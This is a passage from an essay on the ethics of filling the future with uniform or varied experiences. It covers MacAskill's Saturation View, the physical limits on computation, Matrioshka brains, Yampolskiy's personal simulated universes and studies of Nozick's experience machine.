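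The Saturation View adds two conditions to this general scheme. First, no number of copies of a single type can light the whole landscape, and they always leave at least some fixed amount of value unrealized. Second, barely good experiences, even all together, cannot light as much of the landscape as better experiences can.

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells represent types of experience that are substantially good or bad, and the central cell represents experiences close to neutral. An outer experience spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and every adjacent cell, including diagonal ones. This covers four cells in total for a type in a corner of the grid and six for a type in the middle of a side. An experience in the central cell affects only that cell. Brightness is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5 and an intensity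 of 3 gives 0.75.

In one of his examples, two experiences of a corner type have wellbeing levels of 3 and 5, so together they put 2 units of intensity into each of four cells. An experience of a neighbouring side type, with a wellbeing level of 6, adds 1 unit to each of those cells and to two others. Four cells are now at 3 and two are at 1, for a total brightness of 4. A bad experience in another corner, at −4, puts 1 unit of negative intensity into each of four cells, which subtracts 2 and leaves this small world with a value of 2.

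A monoculture can light at most six cells, so its value always stays below 6, whereas a varied world can light all nine and its value can get arbitrarily close to 9. The figures in the table come from applying MacAskill's rules to three amounts of total wellbeing and do not appear in his draft.

| Total wellbeing | All in one side type | Spread equally over the eight outer types | Extra wellbeing the monoculture needs to draw level |
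|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2 per cent |
| 5.4 | 2.84 | 3.27 | 33 per cent |
| 54 | 5.40 | 7.59 | No amount is enough |

Variety hardly matters when there is little wellbeing in the world. A civilisation with few resources should choose a monoculture if its best design is even 3 per cent more productive than the rest. With a hundred times as much wellbeing, no realistic advantage in efficiency would justify one.

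In the full theory, MacAskill wants brightness to grow almost in proportion to intensity until a vast number of similar experiences exist. One function he suggests is x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), which is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to the ceiling. The second copy of a blissful life is therefore worth almost as much as the first. A near-copy with a different shade of blue in the background is worth about the same as an exact copy, so the theory avoids the sudden jumps in value that come from combining Unification with the total view.

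### How large a repeating unit the view allows

The Saturation View gives a clear reason not to fill the universe with one blissful circuit, but it doesn't rule out every uniform arrangement. On this view, the value of a world depends on which experiences it contains and how many there are of each, not on where they are. A civilisation can therefore put the right mixture into one block and repeat it everywhere, as with the chessboard of beauty and bliss.

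The smallest unit that can be repeated without loss must therefore contain the whole worthwhile range of experience in the right proportions. MacAskill thinks that a near-perfect world would need at least trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Suppose there are 10²⁴ types. A planet of ten billion people who each live for 80 years would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ seconds of experience in total. If each second were of a different type, 40,000 such planets could include every type within one lifetime. One galaxy would have ample room for these planets, and every other galaxy could be a copy of it without loss.

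With 10⁶⁰ types, by contrast, planets like this around every star in the 20 billion galaxies within our reach would not produce them all in a trillion years. A civilisation would then waste an opportunity every time it repeated a type, unless the new types were much less good. Digital minds might have more experiences in the same space, but the same reasoning would apply. So whether a uniform arrangement can be best depends on how many types there are compared with the room available.

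Nobody knows how to count types. MacAskill says we shouldn't read much into types and distances for now, and can treat them as a structure chosen to match our considered judgements about which variety is worth having. A reader on Forethought showed how much this leaves open with the example of a civilisation that endlessly copies one life containing every major good, from romance and friendship to sport, scholarship and art. The civilisation leaves out the life of an artist who lives like a monk and paints only one kind of picture. If types are broad, the copied life covers most of the landscape and there is little reason to object. If they are very fine, the artist's life adds something, but so does every other odd combination, and we may just be collecting permutations.

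MacAskill seems to favour a large landscape. In his replies, he says that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human or descended from humans, because it would lack the experiences of AI systems and alien-like minds.

### What the theory does for population ethics

The total view implies that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It is hard to avoid because one can reach it by steps that each look like an improvement. The first step makes the people with excellent lives a little better off and adds a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second makes everyone equal at a level slightly above the new average, which leaves every life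 barely worth living.

In the nine-cell model, MacAskill starts with 10⁴⁹ excellent lives in each of the eight outer cells, which together score almost 9. Adding 10¹⁰⁰ barely good lives increases the score slightly by raising the central cell's value. But the final step would put everyone into that cell, whose value can't exceed 1. MacAskill thinks this step seemed harmless because we forgot about the variety it destroys. Parfit's picture of the enormous population, whose members eat potatoes and listen to bland background music, has little variety.

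This solution requires that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill defends this condition partly on the grounds that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to come in a barely pleasant form. He also says we may adopt it because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader objected that a life could be full of varied joys and still be barely worth living if it contained almost as much suffering. MacAskill accepts that, if experiences are the basic units, a large enough population of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a population of excellent ones. That doesn't seem repugnant to him, and he is commissioning research on what most people think.

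The ceiling on value also prevents what philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose you can have a very good outcome for certain, or a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much wellbeing and otherwise nothing. The gamble looks better, but accepting 50,000 such trades in a row leaves you with about a 2 in 10²² chance of an unimaginably good outcome, and otherwise nothing. With a ceiling, the trades stop being worthwhile once the extra wellbeing could only come from near-copies of what already exists in abundance. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed score of 4.5 is better than any gamble with less than an even chance of success, if failure leaves the world empty.

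Another reader asked why there should be a ceiling. A logarithm would also favour variety, because it gives diminishing returns to copies. But it grows without limit, so enough barely good lives would again outweigh any population of excellent ones.

The reader's point weakens the fourth argument for variety. Most of the benefits come from the ceiling, and a theory can have a ceiling without giving any weight to variety. MacAskill links the two by arguing that there is only so much landscape to light, so no number of copies of one good life could be better than a rich and varied world. A person might well think that variety improves a world without accepting that stronger claim.

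### Whether variety benefits anyone

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. Commenting on Forethought, he argued that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people's lives worse without making anyone's life better, and that even the person who chose the variety wouldn't care about it if she had to live there. He quoted Bostrom's remark that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

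In a thought experiment, two people are in sealed rooms and will never meet or learn of each other. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In another, one eats the meal and the other has an equally enjoyable foot massage. Neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. But on the Saturation View, the second world is better if the universe already contains enough such meals and fewer such massages.

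MacAskill answers that he is making a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about how well off each person is. If strict Pareto rules out claims of that kind, it also rules out any value that art, knowledge or the natural environment might have apart from wellbeing. Pluralists who believe in such values would have to give them up to use Thornley's objection, while hedonists can use it because they don't believe in those values anyway.

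A defender of variety might add that the total view also ranks worlds by something nobody experiences, since no single person feels the sum of everyone's pleasures. The hedonist can reply that the sum consists entirely of joys that people do feel, each counted at full strength, whereas the Saturation View counts a joy for less because it resembles others. This is a real difference, but if it counts against valuing variety, it also counts against valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose the two people in the sealed rooms have wellbeing levels of 2 and 10, and we could change them to 6 and 6. Anyone who thinks this would be better because it is more equal also cares about a relation that neither person feels.

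MacAskill's other reply returns to variety within a life. If you choose many wonderful experiences over your single best moment repeated, the later moments of your life are each slightly worse than they could have been. We don't think this is objectionable, because the life as a whole is richer. But you live through all of those moments and can prefer a varied life, whereas nobody lives through all the lives in a universe. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life, though he says he wouldn't rely too heavily on the metaphysics.

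The most unsettling examples involve people who already exist. If a rescuer can save either eleven identical people or ten who are all different, and the world already has very many people like the eleven, the theory could favour saving the ten. Yet each of the eleven could fairly say that her life matters as much to her as anyone else's does to them. One Forethought commenter, who had an identical twin, asked whether he was worth less than other people. Partly because of such cases, MacAskill prefers to count experiences rather than lives. If the theory compared whole lives, it would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the people with ordinary lives were worse off and would gain more.

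Counting experiences doesn't remove the problem. Another commenter imagined a world where many people had already enjoyed perfect bliss but nobody had ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. Giving one person an M&M could then be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of people whose lives are not worth living. The function x/(x + 1) shows how this happens. If a region of the landscape already has a million units of intensity, another million add only 0.0000005 to its brightness. A pleasure of 0.001 units in a dark region of the same size adds about 0.001, roughly 2,000 times as much.

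Some of this results from the simple function, and in the full theory MacAskill could require astronomical numbers of similar experiences before returns diminish so sharply. The condition on barely good experiences might also limit how much value an M&M can add. But the example is still possible in principle, because if the value of a kind of bliss has any ceiling, more bliss of that kind eventually adds almost no value.

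### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The Saturation View violates separability, since the value of a new life depends on which lives already exist. The standard objection is that we shouldn't have to study ancient Egypt to decide whom to create. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley imagines a scientist who can create either a close duplicate of Tutankhamun or an entirely new person. He finds it implausible that the better choice could depend on whether the pharaoh liked the taste of honey. He was criticising a different group of theories, but the example also applies to the Saturation View, because a taste for honey would bring some of the duplicate's experiences closer to ones that have already occurred.

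MacAskill regards the violation as unavoidable. A world is varied when the things in it differ from one another, so nobody can value variety and also hold that background lives never matter. He argues that his theory violates separability less than most of its rivals do. If two populations light entirely separate parts of the landscape, their combined value is exactly the sum of their separate values. Each experience lights only a tiny area, so small populations will rarely overlap. Where they do, returns diminish so slowly that the effect is negligible.

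On these assumptions, one pharaoh's tastes make almost no difference. If exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to create something new instead. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate in ordinary conditions and fails only in extreme ones.

However, a civilisation filling galaxies is in extreme conditions. It would be creating similar lives in astronomical numbers, and the best choice could depend on what aliens beyond its view had already created. MacAskill says the aliens wouldn't affect that choice if their experiences were unlike any that we or our descendants could have, but we have no way of checking whether they are.

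### Varied and uniform hells

MacAskill calls the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against his theory. He imagines a Diverse Hell, where each of an enormous number of people suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. If variety matters for bad experiences as it does for good ones, Diverse Hell could be worse, even though everyone in Uniform Hell suffers at least as much as anyone in Diverse Hell. MacAskill leans towards thinking Diverse Hell is worse but is unsure. Dante's hell and many others contain varied torments, but often because their writers wanted each punishment to fit a sin, and Sisyphus's task is horrifying because it is repetitive.

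If suffering has diminishing returns and a limit, then once there is enough suffering of a familiar kind, adding more makes the world almost no worse. The arithmetic is the same as for the M&M. In a region that already holds a million units of suffering, another million units lower the value of the world by 0.0000005, so a single mild new pleasure could more than make up for them. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

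Imagine a world that contains every possible joy, but also one chamber on every planet where the same torture takes place. If each type of experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape, this torture can subtract only a tiny amount, however many planets there are. On the default version of the theory, the world would score almost as high as it would without the chambers. This is alarming for a uniform universe, because a designer would have little reason to remove a flaw from the repeating unit if the flaw were the same everywhere.

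The obvious remedy, adding up suffering without limit as the total view does, brings back the fanaticism the theory was meant to avoid. If only goodness has a ceiling, preventing the worst outcomes takes priority over everything else. A billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast number of lives slightly worse than nothing.

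In his replies, MacAskill mentions a version with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diverse Hell is then no worse than Uniform Hell if they contain the same amount of suffering. But if the total badness of that single type still has a limit, there are more cases where extra suffering adds little badness, because even an entirely new form of torture would add little once there was enough suffering of other kinds.

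MacAskill's best defence is that other theories have the same problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can choose an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. Any theory that limits how bad a world can be implies that the second option is better, if we maximise expected value and the existing suffering is close enough to the limit. MacAskill concludes that we must accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or accept that vast amounts of extra suffering can count for very little. He would make the limit on badness astronomically large, so that extra suffering counts for so little only in situations far outside our experience. A civilisation that repeats one pattern across billions of galaxies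 could be in such a situation.

### If every experience already exists

The universe may already contain every kind of experience infinitely many times. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue for this from two premises. According to cosmic inflation, the universe is infinite, so it contains infinitely many regions of any given size. According to quantum mechanics, only finitely many distinct histories can occur in a region in a finite time. Regions develop independently, so with probability 1 every physically possible history takes place in infinitely many of them. There are therefore infinitely many planets exactly like ours, and infinitely many that differ from ours in each way that physics allows.

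If Knobe and colleagues are right, the desire for a varied universe is already satisfied. They point out that an art collector who prizes a painting because nothing else in the world is like it is factually mistaken. They ask whether the painting needs to be unique in the whole universe, or only within some immense distance. People who value variety could ask the same question.

Infinity also causes problems for the total view, and MacAskill's Saturation View handles some cases better. Suppose one universe contains infinitely many copies of one good life, and another contains those copies plus a few very different good lives. The total view assigns both infinite value, but the Saturation View can rank the second higher because it contains a wider variety of good lives. The Saturation View also gives every infinite world a finite score. Some rival approaches add up wellbeing within an expanding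 region of space, which implies that moving happy planets an inch closer together can make up for any finite amount of extra misery.

Several readers objected that if every type already exists infinitely often, value is already as high as it can be and nothing we do makes any difference. One of them thought this problem was worse for the Saturation View than for theories that satisfy separability. Someone who accepts separability can still say that helping a person here makes things better here, whereas on the Saturation View, whether it is good to help her depends on what exists elsewhere.

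MacAskill concedes in the draft that we may well live in such a universe. One response is to accept that the world is already perfect as far as the landscape is concerned. He leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. A region with infinite intensity then falls short of full brightness by an infinitesimal amount, so another good experience still improves the world infinitesimally. These tiny differences break ties between worlds that would otherwise score the same.

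This rescue has a consequence that MacAskill's draft doesn't mention. A civilisation with finite resources can change the intensity in any region by only a tiny fraction of what is already there, so diminishing returns give it almost no reason to mix designs, as in the earlier example where aliens had already produced most of the beauty and bliss.

To make the universe as a whole more varied, the civilisation should fill all the territory it controls with the one type that best combines needing few resources with being rare elsewhere, unless two types tie.

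## Uniform computing matter running different worlds

Identical circuits can run different programs, so a civilisation could turn every planet in a galaxy into the same computing matter and run a billion very different societies on it. A hedonist, a scholar and a composer might all prefer the same hardware. On this view, people who say that no uniform arrangement of matter suits complex values have confused the hardware with the programs it runs.

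Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and that the capacity to process and store information is a good measure of how much value a civilisation could create. This is a reason to expect wide agreement about the hardware, even if computing is nobody's final goal.

### What a universal computer can run

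A computer is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Even very simple machinery can be universal. *Crystalline Computation* illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. Some patterns, called "glider guns", regularly send out gliders, which are small shapes that travel across the grid. A programmer can build any logic circuit by using gliders as signals and making them collide. A large enough grid could play chess or simulate quantum mechanics, even though every cell obeys the same rule.

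A universal grid that nobody has programmed usually does nothing interesting. When Margolus started a grid of about four million cells at random, it was active for a while and then settled into small, isolated, blinking patterns. Such a grid has 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ possible configurations but typically passes through fewer than 2¹⁴ (16,384) of them before repeating. A galaxy of universal hardware could run whatever a civilisation values, but somebody would still have to choose the programs.

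Universal hardware isn't necessarily efficient either. Margolus recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's 1981 point that the only known general way to simulate a lattice of quantum particles on an ordinary computer takes exponentially more bits than there are particles. Smaller inefficiencies could also matter. If dedicated hardware ran each of two kinds of world 25 per cent faster than universal hardware did, a civilisation that knew how much it wanted of each would do better to build two materials, though universal hardware would suit one that expected to change its mind.

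Margolus still favours crystals of identical elements for general-purpose computing, partly because they are easier to build. A crystal can also grow indefinitely, because each element exchanges signals only with its neighbours. He would make the elements invertible, so that one can always work out the computer's previous state from its present one. Invertible elements can in principle run without friction, so a solid block of them would be much easier to cool. Programmers would have to decide where in the crystal to put each part of a computation, which chip designers now partly decide.

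By his account, his own machine, CAM-8, was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as a supercomputer for simulating lattices, but it didn't have the impact he had hoped for. Most researchers already had access to supercomputers with familiar software, and interest moved to methods that made better use of conventional machines. This shows that the best hardware for one kind of program may be a poor choice for the programs people want to run. It is weak evidence about the distant future, when a civilisation might have millions of years to rewrite its software.

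### Three physical limits

Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. In surroundings at temperature T, it is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that, under the laws of physics, two different states of a closed system never become the same state. The information in an erased bit must therefore go somewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules. A computer that never erases anything avoids this heat, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that every computation can be done this way. In practice, errors occur, and correcting them requires erasing information.

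The Bekenstein bound limits the information a region can store to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the region's mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. Sandberg (1999) calculates in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a proton can therefore store at most 44 bits. He adds that engineers would run into other limits long before they reached the Bekenstein bound.

Lloyd calculates that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. For one kilogram of matter, that is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, to clear the errors. Lloyd thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter might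 perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

The speed limit doesn't favour any particular layout. If the same energy is divided among twice as many circuits, each runs half as fast and the total stays the same. The layout does affect memory and communication. Lloyd compares a kilogram of matter that fills a litre with a kilogram squeezed into a black hole, if a black hole can compute at all. Both perform the same number of operations per second. The litre holds about 2 × 10³¹ bits, but a signal takes about ten billion times as long to cross it as a bit takes to flip. The black hole holds only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, but a signal gets around it in about the time a bit takes to flip.

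The one-litre computer would suit a society of many minds thinking at the same time, while a more compact one would suit a single long chain of reasoning. The best computing matter may therefore depend on what it will run, which would make it hard for people with different values to settle on the hardware before they agree on the programs.

### Why the parts might differ

Even a computer with one purpose needs parts with conflicting design requirements. A stored bit is like a ball in one of two hollows with a ridge between them. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the chance of heat knocking the ball over the ridge is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the ridge, so reliable memory should be cold and have high ridges. Heavier bits also quantum tunnel through the ridge less often. In a logic circuit, however, bits have to flip quickly and often. Somebody building an archive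 to last a billion years would probably choose different materials from somebody building a fast processor.

Sandberg also points out that spreading a computer out makes it easier to cool but lengthens its signal delays. Gravity limits how compact a large computer can be. He estimates that a solid diamond sphere would crush its own chemical bonds if its radius were more than about 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. In one of his designs for a planet-sized computer, connections between the processors take up more than 99.9 per cent of the volume.

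The arrangement could still be uniform, because a designer can put memory, logic, wiring and cooling into one unit and copy it. But heat leaves a planet-sized computer only through its surface, so the best design for the centre may differ from the best design for the crust. The repeating unit might then have to be the whole planet.

Temperature differences are harder to design away. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that alien civilisations might be dormant, waiting for the universe to cool, because a joule of energy could eventually pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilisation does not have to release its waste entropy, or disorder, into the sky. It can put it into any matter that has not yet reached its maximum entropy. If S is the present entropy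 of that matter and S_max the highest it could have with the same energy, the matter can absorb

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

erased bits, at any time and regardless of the temperature of the sky. Two blocks at different temperatures can therefore pay for erasures until their temperatures are equal. By this argument, waiting helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference.

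The reply seems right about the present universe, which is full of hot stars and cold dust. It also means that perfectly uniform matter, with the same temperature and maximum entropy throughout, can correct no more errors unless it can shed heat into a colder sky. A civilisation can repeat the same circuit everywhere, but it needs some places to be hotter or more orderly than others to keep those circuits running.

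### Matrioshka brains

The best-known design for a star-sized computer uses these differences. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes a computer built as shells around a star, nested like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each shell's waste heat powers the cooler shell outside it. A mailing-list post from the same year, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, estimates that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of the star's power, while nested shells might use 80 or 90 per cent.

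The shells would also be made of different materials. Another post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, lists titanium carbide, diamond, silicon and several other materials that engineers could make into computers, each with its own limit on operating temperature. Every shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to keep signal delays short. Using many elements would also let the builders get more computing out of a solar system, which has a limited supply of each. On this plan, the best computing matter would be layered, and the smallest unit a civilisation could repeat would be a star with all its shells.

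Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found little or no advantage for computation in nesting the shells of a Dyson sphere, which is any structure that surrounds a star to capture its light. Wright assumes devices that let light in along one path and out along another, so that a single shell can pass energy down a chain of engines, each slightly cooler than the one before. An ideal shell of this kind extracts nearly all the work that physics allows. Its hotter and cooler parts could sit side by side, with the same arrangement repeated in every patch of the shell.

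Whether the shell should be hot or cold depends on what is scarce. Wright's earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), explains that a large, cold sphere gets more useful energy from starlight and uses less of it per operation. At the lowest possible temperature, a sphere around the Sun could perform about 10⁴⁹ operations per second. But the returns diminish steeply. For a sphere well short of this limit, the temperature falls with the fourth root of the area, so making the area 16 times larger only doubles the rate of computation. If the same material could surround 16 similar stars instead, the rate would be 16 times higher. In the later paper, Wright concludes that the best use of mass is generally a very small, hot sphere.

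A civilisation short of matter would therefore build differently from one short of energy. Computronium, meaning matter that computes as much as possible for its amount, should be hot, while hedonium, which Shulman defined by its pleasure per unit of energy, should be cold. Either way, diminishing returns lead to uniformity, since a builder with plenty of similar stars should put a similar shell around each.

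### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the clearest proposal for serving many values on one kind of hardware. He divides the problem of aligning advanced AI with what people want into three parts: learning each person's values, merging them into something acceptable to all, and building a system that acts on the result. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to merge values, and he thinks it is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests.

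Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts to her values as they change, instead of merging everyone's values. She can be a king or a slave in it, face dangers that match her skill, and undo actions she regrets. She can visit other people's universes, or share one with somebody else if both accept a common set of values and keep the option of a "divorce". Citing an estimate by Bostrom, Yampolskiy writes that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of these universes.

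Running different worlds on uniform computing matter would help with disputes about how to live. If one person wants a world of monasteries and another wants a world of motor racing, neither has to compromise, and nobody has to decide who is right. Yampolskiy also hopes that if the AI in charge of one world fails, the failure will harm only that world.

He claims that the arrangement is better than any compromise for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. That exception is too narrow, because values about what happens to everybody still conflict after each person has a private world. A woman who cares about justice might object if her neighbour's universe contained conscious servants whom he tortured for fun, and no change to her own universe would satisfy her. The AI could hide the neighbour's universe from her, but she wants the torture to stop.

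Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of each universe could be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A user who loved one of them would love someone who felt nothing in return. If the inhabitants are conscious, they have values of their own, and the problem of merging values reappears inside each universe.

Yampolskiy assumes that the AI can already learn people's values accurately, and he leaves several problems to future work. Someone with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical machines that run them. A superintelligent "operating system" would have to divide computing power among the universes, and he doesn't explain what it should do if one person's ideal universe needs a million times as much as another's. He also thinks researchers should study how living in a "fake" world would affect people, even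 if they couldn't tell it from a real one. He suggests that users should probably forget they are in a simulation, though many people would consider that forgetting part of what is wrong with living in one.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, which you would take to be real. He expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines us to a human-made reality.

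These reasons apply to some simulated worlds more than others. Two friends who live in the same simulated town really do talk, quarrel and help each other, and a mathematician there can prove a real theorem. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further and argues that virtual objects are real objects made of data. The first two reasons therefore count much more against a private universe full of zombies than against a shared one full of people, while the reason about man-made reality counts against both.

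Refusals are also hard to interpret. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people mainly want to keep the life they have, so he reversed the choice by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, others that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and the rest that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

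| What students heard about their real lives | Share who would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 per cent |
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13 per cent |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, the prisoners should have wanted to leave too. If only pleasant experiences mattered, more people should probably have left for Monaco than for an unknown life. De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, a preference for what one already has. But about half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives would have given up everything familiar for them, which suggests that they placed some value on reality itself. The groups were also small, and if he divided the students equally, each had 24 people and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent was one student.

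Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias altogether. When he gave people Nozick's original choice, more than 80 per cent refused the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He asked readers what would be best for the stranger, ignoring the effects on his family and assuming the machine never failed. A little over half chose the machine. Weijers concluded that his fairer version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences make a life go well.

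In later experiments, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with pills. They found that 29 per cent of participants would use the classic machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. Much of the resistance to the machine may therefore be to its tanks and wires. Even more participants, 89 per cent, would take a pill that improved their actual abilities, so people also seem to care about what they can really do.

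An experiment by Kelly Inglis (2021) comes closest to hedonium. Inglis described a machine that would give everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. These studies used different people and questions, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap between 5.3 per cent and Weijers's small majority suggests that people object much more to pleasure without a simulated world than to life in one.

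For people born in a simulated society, the status quo would be simulated life, unlike for Nozick's readers. They might regard an offer of life on a physical planet much as De Brigard's students regarded an unknown life outside the machine. Neither their reluctance to leave nor our reluctance to plug in would prove whether simulated life is missing something.

### What a program might not supply

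Some people value wild nature because nobody designed it. A simulated forest, however detailed, could still be the work of a programmer. Building the hardware would also require the civilisation to dismantle real planets, including any with forests. Bennett and colleagues end their main argument with the hope that a powerful civilisation would keep a few stars and supernovae as "a grand public art project", which would take only a small fraction of its resources. That would please people who value stars for their beauty, but someone who values wildness would want the civilisation to have a better reason than beauty for leaving them alone.

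A simulation may not satisfy attachments to particular people. A widower might not want a program that behaves exactly like his late wife, because he loved her, not her behavior. If people are still alive, a shared simulation can connect the actual individuals, provided that each survives the move into it. Yampolskiy mentions that users could keep their biological bodies, with robots caring for them, and thinks this would probably preserve their identity better than emulation. Some of the matter would then have to be bodies, food and robots.

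Running a program might also not be enough to produce consciousness. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2014) examines the hypothesis that consciousness is a state of matter with distinctive ways of processing information, which he calls "perceptronium". One of the principles he explores is integration. If running the right program is enough to produce those features, the hardware and the programs can still be chosen separately. But consciousness may depend instead on how the hardware's parts are physically connected. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, an ordinary computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and experience almost nothing.

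Tononi's theory would be especially troublesome for a crystal of identical elements. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that under the theory, a large enough grid of simple, identical logic gates could be more conscious than a human even if it did nothing useful. Aaronson took this as a reason to reject the theory, but Tononi accepted the result. If Tononi is right, the hardware could have its own experience, which might have little to do with the societies its programmers thought they were running.

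If only one kind of hardware can be conscious, but it can have any experience when it runs the right program, the civilisation can still build that hardware everywhere. But if joy needs one material and curiosity another, anyone who values both will need two materials, or a repeating unit that contains both.

### Choosing the programs

Even if none of these doubts succeeds and a civilisation fills its galaxies with the same conscious, universal hardware, it will have a limited number of operations per second to share among programs. The hedonist's arithmetic then applies again, with operations in place of energy. The hardware could run a billion different societies, but a hedonist who holds the total view would fill it with copies of whichever program yields the most pleasure per operation.

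Personal universes don't avoid this result, because Yampolskiy asks how to satisfy people who already exist, while a civilisation with galaxies to fill will mostly be deciding whom to create. A gardener's perfect life might take place within a walled acre, while an explorer's might take a thousand times as much computing. The civilisation could then create a thousand gardeners with the computing needed for one explorer. If they would all be equally happy, the total view would favour the gardeners, and among them the kind that needs the least computing. Anyone who wants explorers as well has to give a reason for valuing a variety of programs, and the fact that the same hardware could run them all isn't such a reason.

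## Dividing resources among different values

People who disagree about which programs to run, or what to build, could divide the galaxies between them instead of agreeing on one plan. How much they would gain depends on how bad each would find it if someone else's plan prevailed everywhere. In ordinary life, losing an argument about ethics usually does people little harm, because people with different moral theories want many of the same things. But they might no longer agree so much if someone had the power to rearrange the universe.

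### Why moral views come apart at the extremes

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) notes that people with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. He thinks happiness is similar. In the research he summarises, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Two people might learn the word "happy" from the same clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. They could agree about almost every comparison they made and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

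Moral theories also agree on familiar cases. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Alexander says that, at the extremes, utilitarianism implies that we should tile the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality implies that we should spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He then admits that the comparison with strength is too mild. Someone with the world's strongest grip still has strong arms, but a believer would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable. He suggests comparing moral theories to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains instead, on which the Red and Green Lines share several stations and then end on opposite sides.

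In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a less fanciful example. Hedonists and people who think wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences agree that good health is worth having, because it helps us enjoy ourselves and get what we want. But once a civilisation has cured every disease, it has to decide what to improve next. A life designed for maximum pleasure might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

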